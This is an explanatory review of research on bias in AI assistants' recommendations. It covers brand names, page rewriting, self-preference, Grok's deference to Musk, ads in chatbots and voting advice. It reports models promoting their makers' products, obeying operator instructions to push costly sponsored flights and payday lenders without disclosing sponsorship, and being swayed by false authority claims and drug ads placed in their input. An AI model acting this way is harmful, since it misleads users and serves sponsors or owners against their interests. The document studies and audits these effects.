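A well-known name can also hurt a product. *What Drives AI Citations?* (Chen and Koudas, 2026) tested small GPT and Gemini models on real questions about home internet and business software. For each question, the models had to choose a top three from five product profiles, with the brand names either shown or hidden. On GPT, showing the names raised Google Fiber's chance of reaching the top three by 12 percentage points and lowered that of Spectrum, a cable provider, by 33. The models ranked the cable provider lower for questions about fibre, even though the facts in the profiles were the same.

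The researchers then rotated the names among the profiles and told the models that the names were random and carried no information. The same profile still reached GPT's top three in 80 percent of answers under one name and 39 percent under another. On Gemini, the spread was 18 percentage points.

So a name's effect depends on what the model associates with it, and this varies by product. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) attached different sellers' names to equivalent offers. Models chose BestBuy, an electronics specialist, in 97 percent of comparisons for electronics but only 51 percent for groceries. Some associations are broader. *Global is Good, Local is Bad?* (Kamruzzaman, Nguyen and Kim, 2024) found that models linked global brands with positive attributes and local brands with negative ones.

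Models may also use a name to guess facts that are missing from the page. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) noticed that when a request specified a price but the listing gave none, models justified choosing a favoured retailer by reasoning that it usually had low prices. When the researchers added the same suitable price to both listings, all five models they tested chose the favoured retailer less often, by 3 to 28 percentage points. Most of the preference remained, so missing prices explain only part of it.

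Song and colleagues also created such a preference in three small models. They invented pairs of retailers and trained the models to pick the better of two products. The same retailer had the better product in 80 percent of the 5,000 training examples. After training, the models chose that retailer in 70 to 75 percent of tests in which both products were equally good. Models trained on examples in which each retailer had the better product half the time showed no preference. This shows that training can make a model favour a company even when it rewards only the choice of better products, though it doesn't prove that commercial models acquired their preferences in the same way.

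### Names in real search results

Chu and Hou's results suggest that a name matters mainly when products are equal. Song and colleagues found a stronger effect when they let 12 models search the web for products, hotels and research papers. A separate model, which could not see the source, judged how many of the user's requirements each result met.

The researchers looked at pairs of results in which one item met one more requirement than the other, and counted the cases where the model selected exactly one of the two. When the worse item came from a site the model generally favoured and the better one from a site it avoided, the model typically chose the worse item 68 percent of the time. This fell to 2 percent when the sites were reversed, and was 19 percent when both items came from neutral sites.

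Part of that gap may come from the listings, since some sites have clearer descriptions. The researchers therefore swapped the web addresses and source names on pairs of equally suitable items, leaving the rest of the text alone. In shopping, models chose the same item 19 to 65 percentage points more often when it was labelled with a favoured source than with an avoided one. This confirms that the source itself affects the choice, but not how much of the 68 percent it explains. It may also be harder to notice that a real listing fails a requirement than to notice a higher rating in a tidy list.

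### Rewriting the page instead

Sellers usually have to keep their name but can rewrite their pages. Monaco and colleagues tested three kinds of rewriting from generative engine optimisation: putting the decisive information first under headings, making the text more fluent, and making it sound more authoritative. They kept a rewrite only if all the numbers were unchanged, its length was within 15 percent of the original, and DeepSeek found no fact added or removed. Each kind of rewrite gained about 0.02 positions on average, and the confidence interval rules out an average gain above 0.05.

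*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) also suggests that style has little effect. It tested rewriting methods on more than 1,900 queries, including requests for retail products, video games and books. Most methods were largely ineffective, and moving a document higher in the list the model read had a much larger effect.

Advice to sellers on getting cited may look more effective than it is because popular websites follow it more often. Chen and Koudas collected 90 days of answers about home internet and found that pages with a block of frequently asked questions received 18 percent more citations than other pages. Among pages of the same website, the blocks made no significant difference. Pages whose titles and paragraphs matched users' questions did get more citations, but the page features they measured explained only 2.8 percent of the variation in how often ChatGPT cited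 different pages of a site. How often ChatGPT's own searches returned each page, and how high they ranked it, explained 32 percent.

Chu and Hou, however, found that a change of text could defeat the leading brand. They added a sentence to the invented brand's description stating that dermatologists had helped develop the product and that a clinical trial with 120 participants had validated it. The invented brand then won 73 percent of trials, up from about 4 percent. A 0.1-star advantage had won 64.3 percent and a 0.2-star advantage 76.7 percent, so the claim was worth about

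0.1 + 0.1 × (73.3 − 64.3) / (76.7 − 64.3) = 0.17 stars

The invented brand won 51 percent of trials with claims about its popularity, but only 12 percent with warnings of limited stock. Exaggeration did not always help. When the authority claim included a Stanford partnership, a journal article and an award, the brand won 93 percent of trials on GPT. On Claude, it won only 9 percent, down from 55 percent with the milder claim.

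The two papers disagree about rewriting because they changed different things. Monaco and colleagues changed the style but kept the facts, and told the model writing the authoritative version not to add guarantees or promises. Chu and Hou added a false claim about a trial. A shopper who believed the claim would also have preferred that product, so their result shows that an unsupported claim influenced the models, not that confident prose did. The models had no web search to check the claim.

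Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?*, attached false claims, including invented prestigious brands and sales figures, to options slightly worse than the best one. Even larger models such as Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 often chose the worse option, though they could identify the best one. These results suggest that sellers gain almost nothing from honest rewriting but can benefit from false evidence, at least until assistants start to check it.

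### When every brand optimises

A claim that works for one seller may stop working when its competitors copy it. Chu and Hou reused their lists of ten identical products and gave the authority claim to one, three, six and then all nine of the invented brands. They kept the well-known brand's description neutral throughout.

| Invented brands with the claim | Well-known brand's share of recommendations |
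|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 20% |
| 3 | 55% |
| 6 | 75% |
| 9 | 94% |

When only one brand made the claim, it received about 80 percent of the recommendations. As more brands made the same claim, it no longer distinguished them, and the models went back to recommending the familiar brand. When all nine brands made it, each gained less than 1 percent.

Chu and Hou compare this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by acting selfishly, but all do worse when everyone does so. Each invented brand gains by adding the claim, whatever the others do, but when all of them add it, together they get less than when only one does. The researchers also stress that invented brands without the claim received none of 1,414 recommendations. But those brands had also received none before any brand added the claim, so by staying out they missed only a chance to gain. Results may also differ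 in a real market, where sellers would make different claims and the leading brand would make some too.

Puerto and colleagues also found that gains shrank as more documents used the same method, so an optimisation technique's early success is a poor guide to its value once many documents use it.

### Investment advice

Zhi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation*, found an earlier sign of favouritism in financial advice. They asked seven models to recommend stocks, funds, cryptocurrencies and savings accounts, varying details such as the budget and the investor's tolerance for risk. Every model's three largest stock allocations included Microsoft. Qwen-Plus, a Chinese model, put 32 percent of the money it allocated to stocks into Apple.

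They measured concentration with the Gini index. With n products sorted from least to most recommended, and xᵢ as the number of recommendations for product i, it is

G = Σ (2i − n − 1) xᵢ / (n Σ xᵢ)

The index is 0 if every product gets the same number of recommendations and approaches 1 if one of many products gets them all. It averaged 0.94 for the amounts of money recommended.

This number is hard to interpret because n includes only products that the model named at least once. A model that names ten stocks 100 times each scores 0. If it also names 90 obscure stocks once each, its score rises to 0.82, although its advice has become more varied. The study also didn't swap names, so it can't show whether the models favoured Apple for its name or for its business. An index fund holds more of Apple and Microsoft than of most companies, though far less than 32 percent.

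The later name-swap experiments show that a name by itself can change a shopping recommendation, which Zhi and colleagues could not establish for shares. They also support Zhi and colleagues' finding that prompting did little to reduce bias. The four prompting methods in that study, including an instruction to treat all groups fairly, lowered the Gini index by only 0.02 on average. Khan and colleagues likewise found that telling models not to favour any news source did little. When Song and colleagues told models that a retailer's web address had no relation to price, the models' choices barely changed. Telling them that the less favoured retailer was usually cheap reduced the preference by 7 to 23 percentage points, but that replaces one bias with another.

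### How far to trust a name swap

Removing the names from a page doesn't always hide whose page it is. Monaco and colleagues showed the models the target pages without names and asked which brand each belonged to. The models were right 38 percent of the time overall, with Gemini at 65 percent and DeepSeek at 14 percent. All four models always recognised the two pages from the skincare brand The Ordinary. In the experiment itself, nobody asked the models to guess, so these rates are upper bounds on how often they recognised the brands there.

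A model that recognises an ASICS page under the name Kervino may still rank the shoe as an ASICS, which would understate the effect of the name, or take the page for a counterfeit, which would overstate it. There is little sign of either, since no ranking answer mentioned the original brand when the page carried another one, and the true brand's gain was unrelated to how often the models recognised the page. However, the real product name added 0.24 positions on the more recognisable pages and only 0.03 on the others, so some of the 0.44 seems to depend on recognising a particular product.

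Invented names are a larger problem, because a model might reasonably treat a brand absent from its training data as fake, especially in a crowded market. A real start-up would have some reviews or press coverage that an assistant could find by searching, but these experiments ran without search. The penalty for an invented name may therefore be larger than the penalty for a real newcomer. Monaco and colleagues suggest testing companies founded after a model's training ended, with search turned on.

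Users seldom give an assistant several complete, comparable pages, so the assistant has to find them, and a brand can gain or lose its advantage during the search. Chu and Hou tested a simple search tool that ranked their product descriptions by similarity to the user's request. When the tool passed only the top five of ten descriptions to the model, the well-known brand was never among them, so the model never recommended it. When the tool passed on all ten, the model recommended that brand every time.

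Chen and Koudas found that when ChatGPT's model would have recommended a brand from memory, it wrote that brand into its search queries in 67 percent of cases, compared with 11 percent otherwise. Familiar names may therefore have an advantage before the model compares any pages, and a name swap cannot measure that advantage.

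## Tests where the provider has a stake in the answer

The brands in these name-swap experiments had no ties to the companies that made the models. But when people ask an assistant which AI model to use, the provider's own product is one of the possible answers. Some providers also earn advertising money from companies that their assistants discuss. Amazon has a similar conflict of interest when it ranks its own brands, but an assistant's provider can also shape the wording of the advice.

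### Models that rank their own makers

Self-preference is favouritism toward the assistant's own provider or its products. For *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations* (2026), Dubash and Friedler audited models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their prompts covered coding, mathematics, scientific reasoning, general knowledge and operational tasks. They recorded how each company's models ranked its own products and those of competitors, then compared these rankings with scores on performance benchmarks, the standard tests of what models can do. The quantity of interest is

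self-preference = rank by benchmark score − rank in the model's answer

On average, models ranked their own company's products 0.2 positions higher than the benchmarks justified. The bias appeared in all three providers' models and was strongest in OpenAI's.

An average change of 0.2 can matter, depending on where in the list it happens. A move from second to first place can decide which product a user tries, while a move from fourth to third hardly matters.

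An older test, *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), gives the same provider the highest scores. It uses 660 prompts designed to provoke six kinds of manipulative behaviour in chatbots, including "brand bias", defined as making the chatbot's own company, model or product seem better in any way. The paper tested 14 models, all now outdated, and used three of them to judge the answers.

| Models | Answers with brand bias |
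|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o) | 31–64% |
| Google (Gemini 1.0 and 1.5) | 25–41% |
| Meta (Llama 3 70B) | 26% |
| Anthropic (Claude 3 and 3.5) | 10–22% |
| Mistral | 1–8% |

These percentages don't estimate how often ordinary users got such answers, because the prompts were adversarial. The judge models also came from companies with a stake in the results (Anthropic, Google and OpenAI), and the Gemini judge rated Gemini's answers on brand bias more leniently than the other two did. Kran and colleagues concluded that some models are "explicitly designed" to favour their developers' products, but a count of answers can't show what a developer intended.

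### Is the provider's model simply better?

DarkBench had no baseline for model quality. If a user asked for the best chatbot and GPT-4 named itself, a judge could count this as brand bias even if GPT-4 was the best at the time. OpenAI had some of the strongest models in the test, while Mistral 7B, which scored 1 percent, was small and relatively weak. Part of the difference between providers may therefore reflect the quality of their products.

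Dubash and Friedler largely avoid this problem by using benchmarks, but benchmarks introduce a smaller one. A benchmark measures accuracy on a fixed set of tasks, while a user may also care about price, speed or how well a model follows instructions. If a company's models excel at something the benchmarks leave out, an honest ranking would still look like self-preference.

A second baseline needs no benchmark. The auditor asks every company's models to rank the same products and calculates

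self-preference of A = rank that other companies' models give A − rank that A's model gives A

If models from Anthropic and Google also rank GPT first for mathematics, GPT ranking itself first is not evidence of bias. This comparison fails only if the other models share an error, for example because they all learned from the same outdated reviews.

Differences in the model's knowledge are harder to rule out as a cause. Its training data may include more documentation about its own family than about competitors, and it lacks information about competing models released after its training ended. It might then recommend its own family for the same reason that the models in the name-swap experiments favored ASICS over the invented brand Kervino. To separate this familiarity bias from bias toward the provider, an auditor could place instructions before the question that describe the same model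 as a Google product in half of the trials and an OpenAI product in the other half. The model's knowledge would stay the same, so any change in its ranking would come from its stated identity. Turning on web search and supplying current facts about every product would reduce the difference in knowledge.

Self-preference could also extend to the provider's whole industry. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) examines whether models rank AI above other plausible options when people ask for advice about investments, education, careers and other matters. One of its tests compares models' salary estimates for AI jobs with their estimates for closely matched jobs in other fields. Salaries are useful here because they have a correct value, while AI has no objectively correct place in a list of promising careers.

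### Grok and its owner

Three episodes in 2025 concerned a provider's owner rather than its products. Grok, the assistant built into the social network X, was made at the time by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

In February, users who asked Grok 3 who spread the most misinformation found in its displayed reasoning an instruction to ignore all sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, then xAI's head of engineering, confirmed on X that the instruction was real. He said an employee had added it without approval and that the company had removed it.

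In July, users noticed that Grok 4 sometimes searched X for Musk's posts before answering controversial questions. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced this with a question about the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. The instructions he could obtain from Grok included nothing about consulting Musk, and he thought the behaviour was probably unintended. xAI then gave a similar explanation, saying that when a user asked for Grok's opinion, the model reasoned that it had none of its own and that xAI had made it, so it searched for what xAI or Musk had said. xAI changed the instructions to stop this.

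In November, The Guardian and other outlets collected answers in which Grok praised Musk extravagantly, including a claim that he was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James. Musk blamed adversarial prompting, in which users word questions to provoke such answers.

The February episode is good evidence that a provider's instructions can cause favouritism, because users saw the text and the company confirmed it. The July episode shows that an assistant can defer to its owner without being instructed to, if the model knows who its owner is and can search for that person's views. The cause of the November answers is uncertain. Leading questions may have produced some of them, but that doesn't explain why the praise was so extreme.

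When a provider publishes its model's instructions, as xAI began to do in May 2025, an auditor could test their effect directly. The auditor would send the same questions through the API with the instructions, without them, and with the owner's name replaced by another. Asking a neutral question such as "Who is fitter, A or B?" in both orders would also show whether flattery depends on leading questions.

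### Where assistants show advertisements

On January 16, 2026, OpenAI announced its first tests of ads in ChatGPT, two days after Google said it had no current plans for ads in its Gemini app (Goldman, 2026, *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins*). The table lists what providers had officially documented by May 2026, according to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*.

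| Assistant | Advertising |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Labelled ads below the answer, on the Free and Go plans |
| Microsoft Copilot | Ads below the answer, with a sentence linking them to the conversation |
| Google AI Overviews | Ads above or below the overview, and inside it in some markets |
| Meta AI | No disclosed paid placement in chats, but chats may help select ads on Meta's other platforms |
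| Perplexity | Product cards, in which the company says sellers can't buy a place |
| Claude | None, and Anthropic promises to keep it ad-free |

ChatGPT's ads started in the United States and reached 31 European markets in August. According to OpenAI's help page for advertisers, *Ads in ChatGPT*, they aren't shown to subscribers to the Plus, Pro and Business plans or to users OpenAI identifies as under 18. Google's AI Mode for search and Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus also carry ads, according to Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?*.

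The best data on how often ads appear come from *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, a sock-puppet audit that Emma Lurie and three colleagues published in August 2026. According to Communicate's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*, the researchers created 91 accounts representing people from neighbourhoods with different incomes and racial compositions. They used 335 prompts in more than 127,000 conversations and collected 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers, or fewer than three ads per 100 conversations. Ads were more common when people wanted to buy something. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues cite the audit as finding ads in 10 to 14 percent of product-recommendation sessions.

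Accounts from poorer neighbourhoods saw more ads. For every extra $1,000 in median household income, the odds of seeing an ad fell by 2 percent. Over a difference of $50,000, that multiplies the odds by

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

so if an account saw ads in 10 percent of conversations, an account from the richer neighbourhood would see them in about 4 percent. The audit could not determine why. The advertisers' targeting might explain it, or the accounts' conversations might have differed. It also concerns who sees ads, which is a separate matter from what the answers recommend.

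OpenAI promises that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers and that advertisers can't see users' conversations. When it began testing ads, it also said they could not appear near sensitive subjects such as health, mental health and politics. Lurie and colleagues found that the ads were clearly separate from the answers. This supports OpenAI's description of the layout, but an answer could favour an advertiser even if the ad is in a separate box.

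### A paired test of OpenAI's promise

Testers can look for influence by checking whether ChatGPT recommends the companies that advertise beside its answers. Floodlight, which sells advertising services, ran 550 product queries, and 84 percent returned no ads. The Star-Telegram published its results under the title *The brand ChatGPT recommends is almost never the one advertising*.

This is weak evidence that advertising doesn't affect ChatGPT's answers. Companies that ChatGPT already recommends have less reason to pay for an ad, so advertisers may be mostly the brands it leaves out. A campaign could raise such a brand's mention rate from 1 to 5 percent, and ChatGPT would still rarely recommend it. Frequent matches between ads and answers would be just as hard to interpret. OpenAI selects ads partly by their relevance to the conversation, so an ad could match the answer because both respond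 to the same question.

A better test compares the same questions with and without an active campaign. This follows the definition of commercial influence in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, which compares the model's output under an intervention with its output under none. For one brand, the calculation is

influence = mention rate with the campaign on − mention rate with it off

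The test could work as follows:

1. Find a company that agrees to let the auditor switch its campaign on and off. The auditor could also run a campaign for a small real business, because OpenAI opened its self-service advertising platform to all advertisers in May 2026.
2. Divide several weeks into half-day blocks and toss a coin to decide whether the campaign runs in each block.
3. Ask the same questions in every block, using new accounts on the free plan in a country where ChatGPT shows ads. The API won't do, because *ChatGPT Shows Ads* reports that its users don't receive them.
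4. Count the brand's mentions in all the answers, including those that came without an ad. Conversations that attract an ad differ from the others, so counting only those would bias the result.
5. Compare the averages of the "on" and "off" blocks, treating each block as one observation.

The test needs many answers. If the brand appears in 20 percent of answers without the campaign, the auditor needs about 1,100 independent answers in each condition to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise to 25 percent. But if the campaign affects only answers that come with its ad, and the ad appears with 12 percent of all answers, the five-point effect averages only 0.6 points, and detecting it takes about 70,000 answers in each condition. Lurie and colleagues' audit was almost that large in total, so the test is feasible but expensive. A high bid on a narrow subject would make the ad appear more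 often and reduce the number of answers needed.

No published audit seems to have done this. In November 2026, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues wrote in *Ads for Agents* that they knew of only one audit of ads in a deployed chatbot, by Lurie and colleagues. The expansion to Europe made an easier test possible. An auditor who had collected answers in those countries before August could check whether the chatbot mentioned European advertisers more often afterwards, compared with countries where nothing changed.

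*OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that users can't check whether a provider has subtly altered answers to favour a product unless they have access to the provider's training data and methods. The paired test needs no such access, so it would partly answer this objection, but it would detect only influence that starts and stops with the campaign. If a provider trained its model to favour big advertisers in general, that preference would remain while one campaign was off, and the test would show no difference.

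### A drug advertisement in the model's input

An ad's text can't influence a model's answer if the software adds the ad to the page after the model has finished. Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai tested what happens when the model does read the ad. Their paper, *Ad-verse Effects*, appeared in The Lancet Digital Health in November 2026, and Shryock (2026) described it in *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads*.

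The researchers gave 12 models, including some from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, 33 clinical cases written by physicians. Each case described a patient and offered a choice of treatments. The models received each case either alone or directly after a real, clearly labelled drug advertisement, with nothing else changed. Across 258,559 responses, the models chose the advertised drug 35 percent of the time without the ad and 47.6 percent with it. In four cases, models went from never choosing the drug to always choosing it.

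The ads often shifted recommendations from one medically appropriate treatment to another. They did not clearly increase recommendations for unsupported supplements or clearly inferior drugs. Similarly, Chu and Hou found that a brand name had the most influence when products were otherwise equal. The ads' effect is hard for a patient or doctor to notice because each answer looks reasonable by itself. The models explicitly mentioned the ad in only 29.9 percent of a subset of free-text answers.

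Comparing responses with and without an ad doesn't show why the ad had an effect. The ad's claims may have influenced the models, or mentioning the drug first may have been enough. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by adding a third version of each case, preceded by a neutral description of the same drug. The study also didn't examine whether anyone's treatment changed.

The study shows that labeling an ad isn't enough to stop it from influencing the answer once it is in the model's input. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's promise, because ChatGPT displays its ads below the answer and OpenAI excluded health from its advertising test.

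Some ads already reach models this way. Assistants increasingly call outside tools, such as a shop's product search, through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. Pouryousef and colleagues contacted 101,363 open servers that offer such tools and found evidence of advertising on 579 of them, or 0.57 percent. When they called the tools, 226 servers returned ads. Only 9.3 percent of the 6,499 ads they examined had an explicit "sponsored" label, and 64.9 percent of the links hid their destination. Few servers carry ads so far, but an assistant that receives one often has no label to pass on to the user.

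A label may make an ad less effective without cancelling the effect of its content. According to Pouryousef and colleagues, earlier experiments found that AI agents were less likely to choose an item marked "Sponsored", although this effect was weaker when the instructions said the agent served a booking platform. That finding is compatible with the drug study, which compared labelled ads with no ads.

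### Models told to favour a sponsor

A provider that wanted to promote its advertisers could tell the model to do so. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested how 23 models respond to such an instruction. Each model played a flight-booking assistant whose operator earned commission from certain airlines and had suggested, but not required, that it prioritise them. The model then had to recommend either a sponsored flight or a similar one at little more than half the price. The researchers chose the sponsors at random in each trial, so a preference for particular airlines can't explain the results.

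Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83 percent for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50 percent for GPT-5.1, 37 percent for Gemini 3 Pro and 28 percent for Claude 4.5 Opus. On average, models recommended it to 64 percent of users whose messages suggested a privileged background and 49 percent of those who seemed disadvantaged.

In a follow-up, Wu and colleagues stated the user's wealth and the commission rate and fitted a logistic regression:

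log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α + β × (cₙ − cₛ)/w + γ × r × cₛ

Here cₙ and cₛ are the prices of the ordinary and sponsored flights, w is the user's wealth and r is the commission rate. The intercept α measures the model's general tendency to recommend the sponsor. A positive β means the model does this less often when the extra cost is large relative to the user's wealth, and a positive γ means it does so more often when the company earns more. Most models responded to the user's wealth, but they responded less consistently to commission. When users could afford only the cheaper ticket, models still recommended the expensive one in 21 percent of trials on average.

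The same models behaved differently in other situations. When a user asked to book a specific unsponsored flight, every model sometimes brought up the sponsored alternative, and Grok 4.1 Fast always did. The researchers detected no false statements about the flights, but when models mentioned the sponsored option, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65 percent of the time on average. Claude 4.5 Opus, which recommended sponsors relatively rarely, almost never disclosed the sponsorship. In another test, users in financial trouble asked for advice, and the instructions told the model to promote payday lenders when necessary for the user's benefit. Claude 4.5 Opus promoted them in at most 1 percent of answers, and the other models shown in the results in at least 60 percent.

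*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments with ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, and two older OpenAI models. The open models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9 percent of the time on average, ranging from 17 to 81 percent. The two OpenAI models mentioned payday lending in all 200 trials. That count came from a keyword search, which would also include answers that warned against such loans. Maier and colleagues estimated this error at below 2 percent from a manual check of 30 answers, which is too few to establish so low a rate.

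Their first attempt at the replication also shows how easily such an audit can go wrong. They used a language model to judge the answers and at first limited its output to 64 tokens (short pieces of text). One judge used all 64 on hidden reasoning and returned no verdict, so the rate of sponsored recommendations appeared to be 4.7 percent. Later, the judge received the tested models' private reasoning along with their answers. It found the word "sponsoring" in the reasoning and wrongly concluded that the models had told the user about the sponsorship.

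These experiments show how models behave when an operator asks them to favour a sponsor. They provide no evidence that ChatGPT or any other assistant receives such instructions. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro, 2026) tested the separate question of whether people follow sponsored suggestions.

Telling models to act solely in the customer's interest worked only for some of them. In tests by Wu and colleagues, many models given this instruction recommended the sponsor less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended it more often in all but one condition, often in over 90 percent of trials. Maier and colleagues had more success when the user asked for a neutral comparison table before the recommendation. The sponsored share fell from 46.9 to 1.0 percent on the open models and from 53 percent to zero on the two OpenAI models. A table puts the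 two prices side by side, which makes the expensive flight hard to justify. It would help less if the assistant left out the cheaper option, but the experiment did not test this because the model always had exactly two flights to compare.

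## Simulated voters who ask for voting advice

Voting advice is easier to audit than shopping advice because the only possible answers are the parties or candidates on the ballot, and most of them publish their positions. An auditor can therefore invent a voter with known opinions, give those opinions to an assistant, and independently calculate which party matches them best. This uses the user's stated needs as the baseline, which is rarely possible in audits of phone recommendations because shoppers state so few needs.

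Many European voters already use tools that make this calculation without a language model. *Fact check* (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, 2025) describes two Dutch ones, StemWijzer and Kieskompas, which ask about 30 questions and compare the answers with the parties' positions. Germany's Wahl-O-Mat works similarly. The makers of these tools explain their methods, so anyone can find out why a tool matched a voter with a party.

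### How to match a voter with a party

Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, used a typical matching rule for their study of German voters. It scores the agreement between a voter and party j, which political scientists call congruence:

congruence with party j = −Σ wᵢ × |xᵢ − zᵢⱼ|

Here xᵢ is the voter's position on issue i and zᵢⱼ is the party's, both on a scale from 1 to 11. The weight wᵢ is how important the voter considers the issue, from 1 to 5. Perfect agreement scores 0, and disagreement makes the score more negative, especially on issues the voter considers important.

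Take an invented voter and two invented parties. Higher positions mean lower taxes, stricter immigration rules, and economic growth before climate protection.

| Issue | Importance | Voter | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes and social services | 3 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Immigration | 5 | 9 | 10 | 7 |
| Climate and growth | 2 | 7 | 9 | 7 |

A: −(3 × 1 + 5 × 1 + 2 × 2) = −12

B: −(3 × 0 + 5 × 2 + 2 × 0) = −10

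Party B is narrowly the better match. If an assistant misplaced B by one point on immigration, putting it at 6, B's score would fall to −15 and the assistant would recommend A.

### 200 profiles for each Dutch party

The Dutch Data Protection Authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) published the statement *AP warns* (2025) a week before the parliamentary election of October 29, 2025. The authority had tested four chatbots, which Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien identify as ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Mistral's Le Chat. It gave them 200 typical voter profiles for each party in parliament, asked for voting advice, and compared the answers with the results from StemWijzer and Kieskompas.

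In over 56 percent of cases, the chatbots' first choice was either the PVV, Geert Wilders's right-wing party, or GroenLinks-PvdA, a left-wing alliance. For one chatbot, the figure was over 80 percent. Four other parties, including the liberal VVD and D66, came first much less often. The farmers' party BBB, the Christian Democratic CDA, the SGP and DENK almost never came first, even when a profile exactly matched their views.

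The 56 percent is far too high for this set of profiles. The published accounts of the test name eleven parties, each with the same number of profiles, so at most 18 percent of the profiles belonged to the PVV and GroenLinks-PvdA combined. Some profiles might fit a neighbouring party just as well, but that can't explain why the chatbots chose a different party when a profile exactly matched one party's views.

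The chatbots' advice partly reflected the voters' opinions. According to Joost van der Burgt, the authority's project manager, one party on the left and one on the right each received nearly all the votes on its side. The chatbots could apparently identify which side a voter was on but had trouble telling apart the parties on that side.

The authority attributes these failures to the way chatbots work. Developers didn't design them as voting aids, and they rely on training data that outsiders can't check and on web pages that may be wrong or outdated. Van der Burgt adds that a model predicts likely words, so it is likely to name a prominent party on the voter's side of the political spectrum. The two parties that the chatbots favoured were also the ones forecasters expected to win the most seats, which resembles the popularity bias in shopping advice. But the chatbots also recommended JA21,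 a fairly young right-wing party with less media coverage, surprisingly often, so fame can't be the whole explanation. The test did not vary anything that would isolate the cause.

### 6,022 German voters

Atkinson and Saproza used survey answers from 6,022 people who said they had voted in Germany's 2025 federal election, whereas the Dutch profiles were artificial. The survey asked people for their positions on the three issues in the example above and how important each issue was to them.

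The researchers gave Gemini 3 Flash these answers in files of 20 respondents, leaving out age and education, and told it to write down the party each person should vote for. They then applied the matching rule to seven parties, using positions from the 2024 Chapel Hill survey, in which experts on each country place its parties on numerical scales. The party with the highest score was the expert model's recommendation.

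Gemini chose the same party as the expert model for just under 70 percent of respondents. Compared with the party they had actually voted for, its advice would have affected their congruence as follows:

- just over half would have gained
- just over a third would have seen no change, because Gemini named the party they had voted for
- just over 12 percent would have lost

The average gain was 7.84 points on a scale whose worst possible score is −150. That equals moving about one and a half points closer to one's party on an issue of the highest importance.

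These gains are less impressive than they look, because the researchers had Gemini consider only the three issues they then used for scoring, whereas the voters may have chosen a party for its leader, its record or its policy on pensions. Almost any sensible method that considers only those three issues should score better on them than people's real votes. Atkinson and Saproza also say they gave Gemini only policy preferences and priorities, but their description of the uploaded dataset includes each person's actual vote. If Gemini saw the votes, its advice could have shifted toward the parties people had already chosen. The comparison with the expert model is a harder test, because the researchers designed both to consider the same three issues.

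Gemini's advice differed most clearly from the expert model's on the far-right AfD. Gemini recommended the AfD to 29 percent of respondents, while the expert model recommended it to 19 to 20 percent. Just under 15 percent of respondents had reported voting for the party. Gemini recommended the left-wing party Die Linke to under 2 percent, compared with 5 percent for the expert model, and it rarely named the BSW, another small party.

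Chance doesn't explain the difference. When the researchers repeated the whole exercise, 15 percent of respondents got a different party, but each party's total was practically identical. They used only one prompt, though, so we don't know whether another wording would have produced the same surplus.

Most of the additional AfD recommendations went to people whom the expert model had matched with the centre-right CDU/CSU or the liberal FDP. When the assistant failed to recommend Die Linke to people whom the model had matched with that party, it usually recommended the centre-left SPD. As in the Netherlands, the assistant usually recommended a party on the correct side of politics, but often not the correct party.

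Atkinson and Saproza suggest several causes. The AfD may appear more often in the training data because it is so controversial. Gemini may also rate the CDU/CSU as softer on immigration than the experts do, which would lead it to recommend the AfD to voters who want strict immigration policy, as in the example with party B. Or its recommendations may follow a different logic, in which voters prefer the party that takes their side most forcefully over the one with the nearest position. In the example, that logic would favour party A, which takes the harder line on immigration.

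An auditor could tell these explanations apart by adding every party's positions to the prompt. If the AfD's surplus disappeared, Gemini's knowledge of the parties probably caused it. If the surplus remained, the auditor could swap the party names while keeping the positions, as in the experiments with product pages. If the surplus then followed the name "AfD" to another party's positions, the name would be the cause. If it stayed with the AfD's original positions, the cause would be how Gemini matches voters to parties.

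The surplus doesn't imply that Gemini itself gives right-wing answers to political questions. Barmettler (2026) gave 66 models the questionnaire from the Swiss voting tool Smartvote in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, and all of them scored to the left of the average member of parliament. But the result depends on the question, since eight leading models agreed most with centrist parties when they voted on 48 real Swiss referendums. A test of a model's own opinions therefore can't replace an audit of the advice it gives to others.

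### Why the two studies reach different verdicts

The Dutch authority warned people not to use chatbots for voting advice. Atkinson and Saproza concluded that Gemini can broadly replicate a voting tool, though they found its biases concerning. The studies took place a year apart and only one company's assistant was in both, so newer models may explain part of the difference in conclusions. But even if an assistant behaved identically in both tests, the two groups could still reach these different conclusions about it.

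Suppose ten parties compete in an election. Two large parties are each the best match for 30 percent of voters, and eight small ones for 5 percent each. An assistant recommends the right party to every voter who matches a large party, but also recommends one of the two large parties to everyone else. Its advice is right 60 percent of the time in a test on a representative sample of voters, but only 20 percent of the time in a test with 200 profiles for each party.

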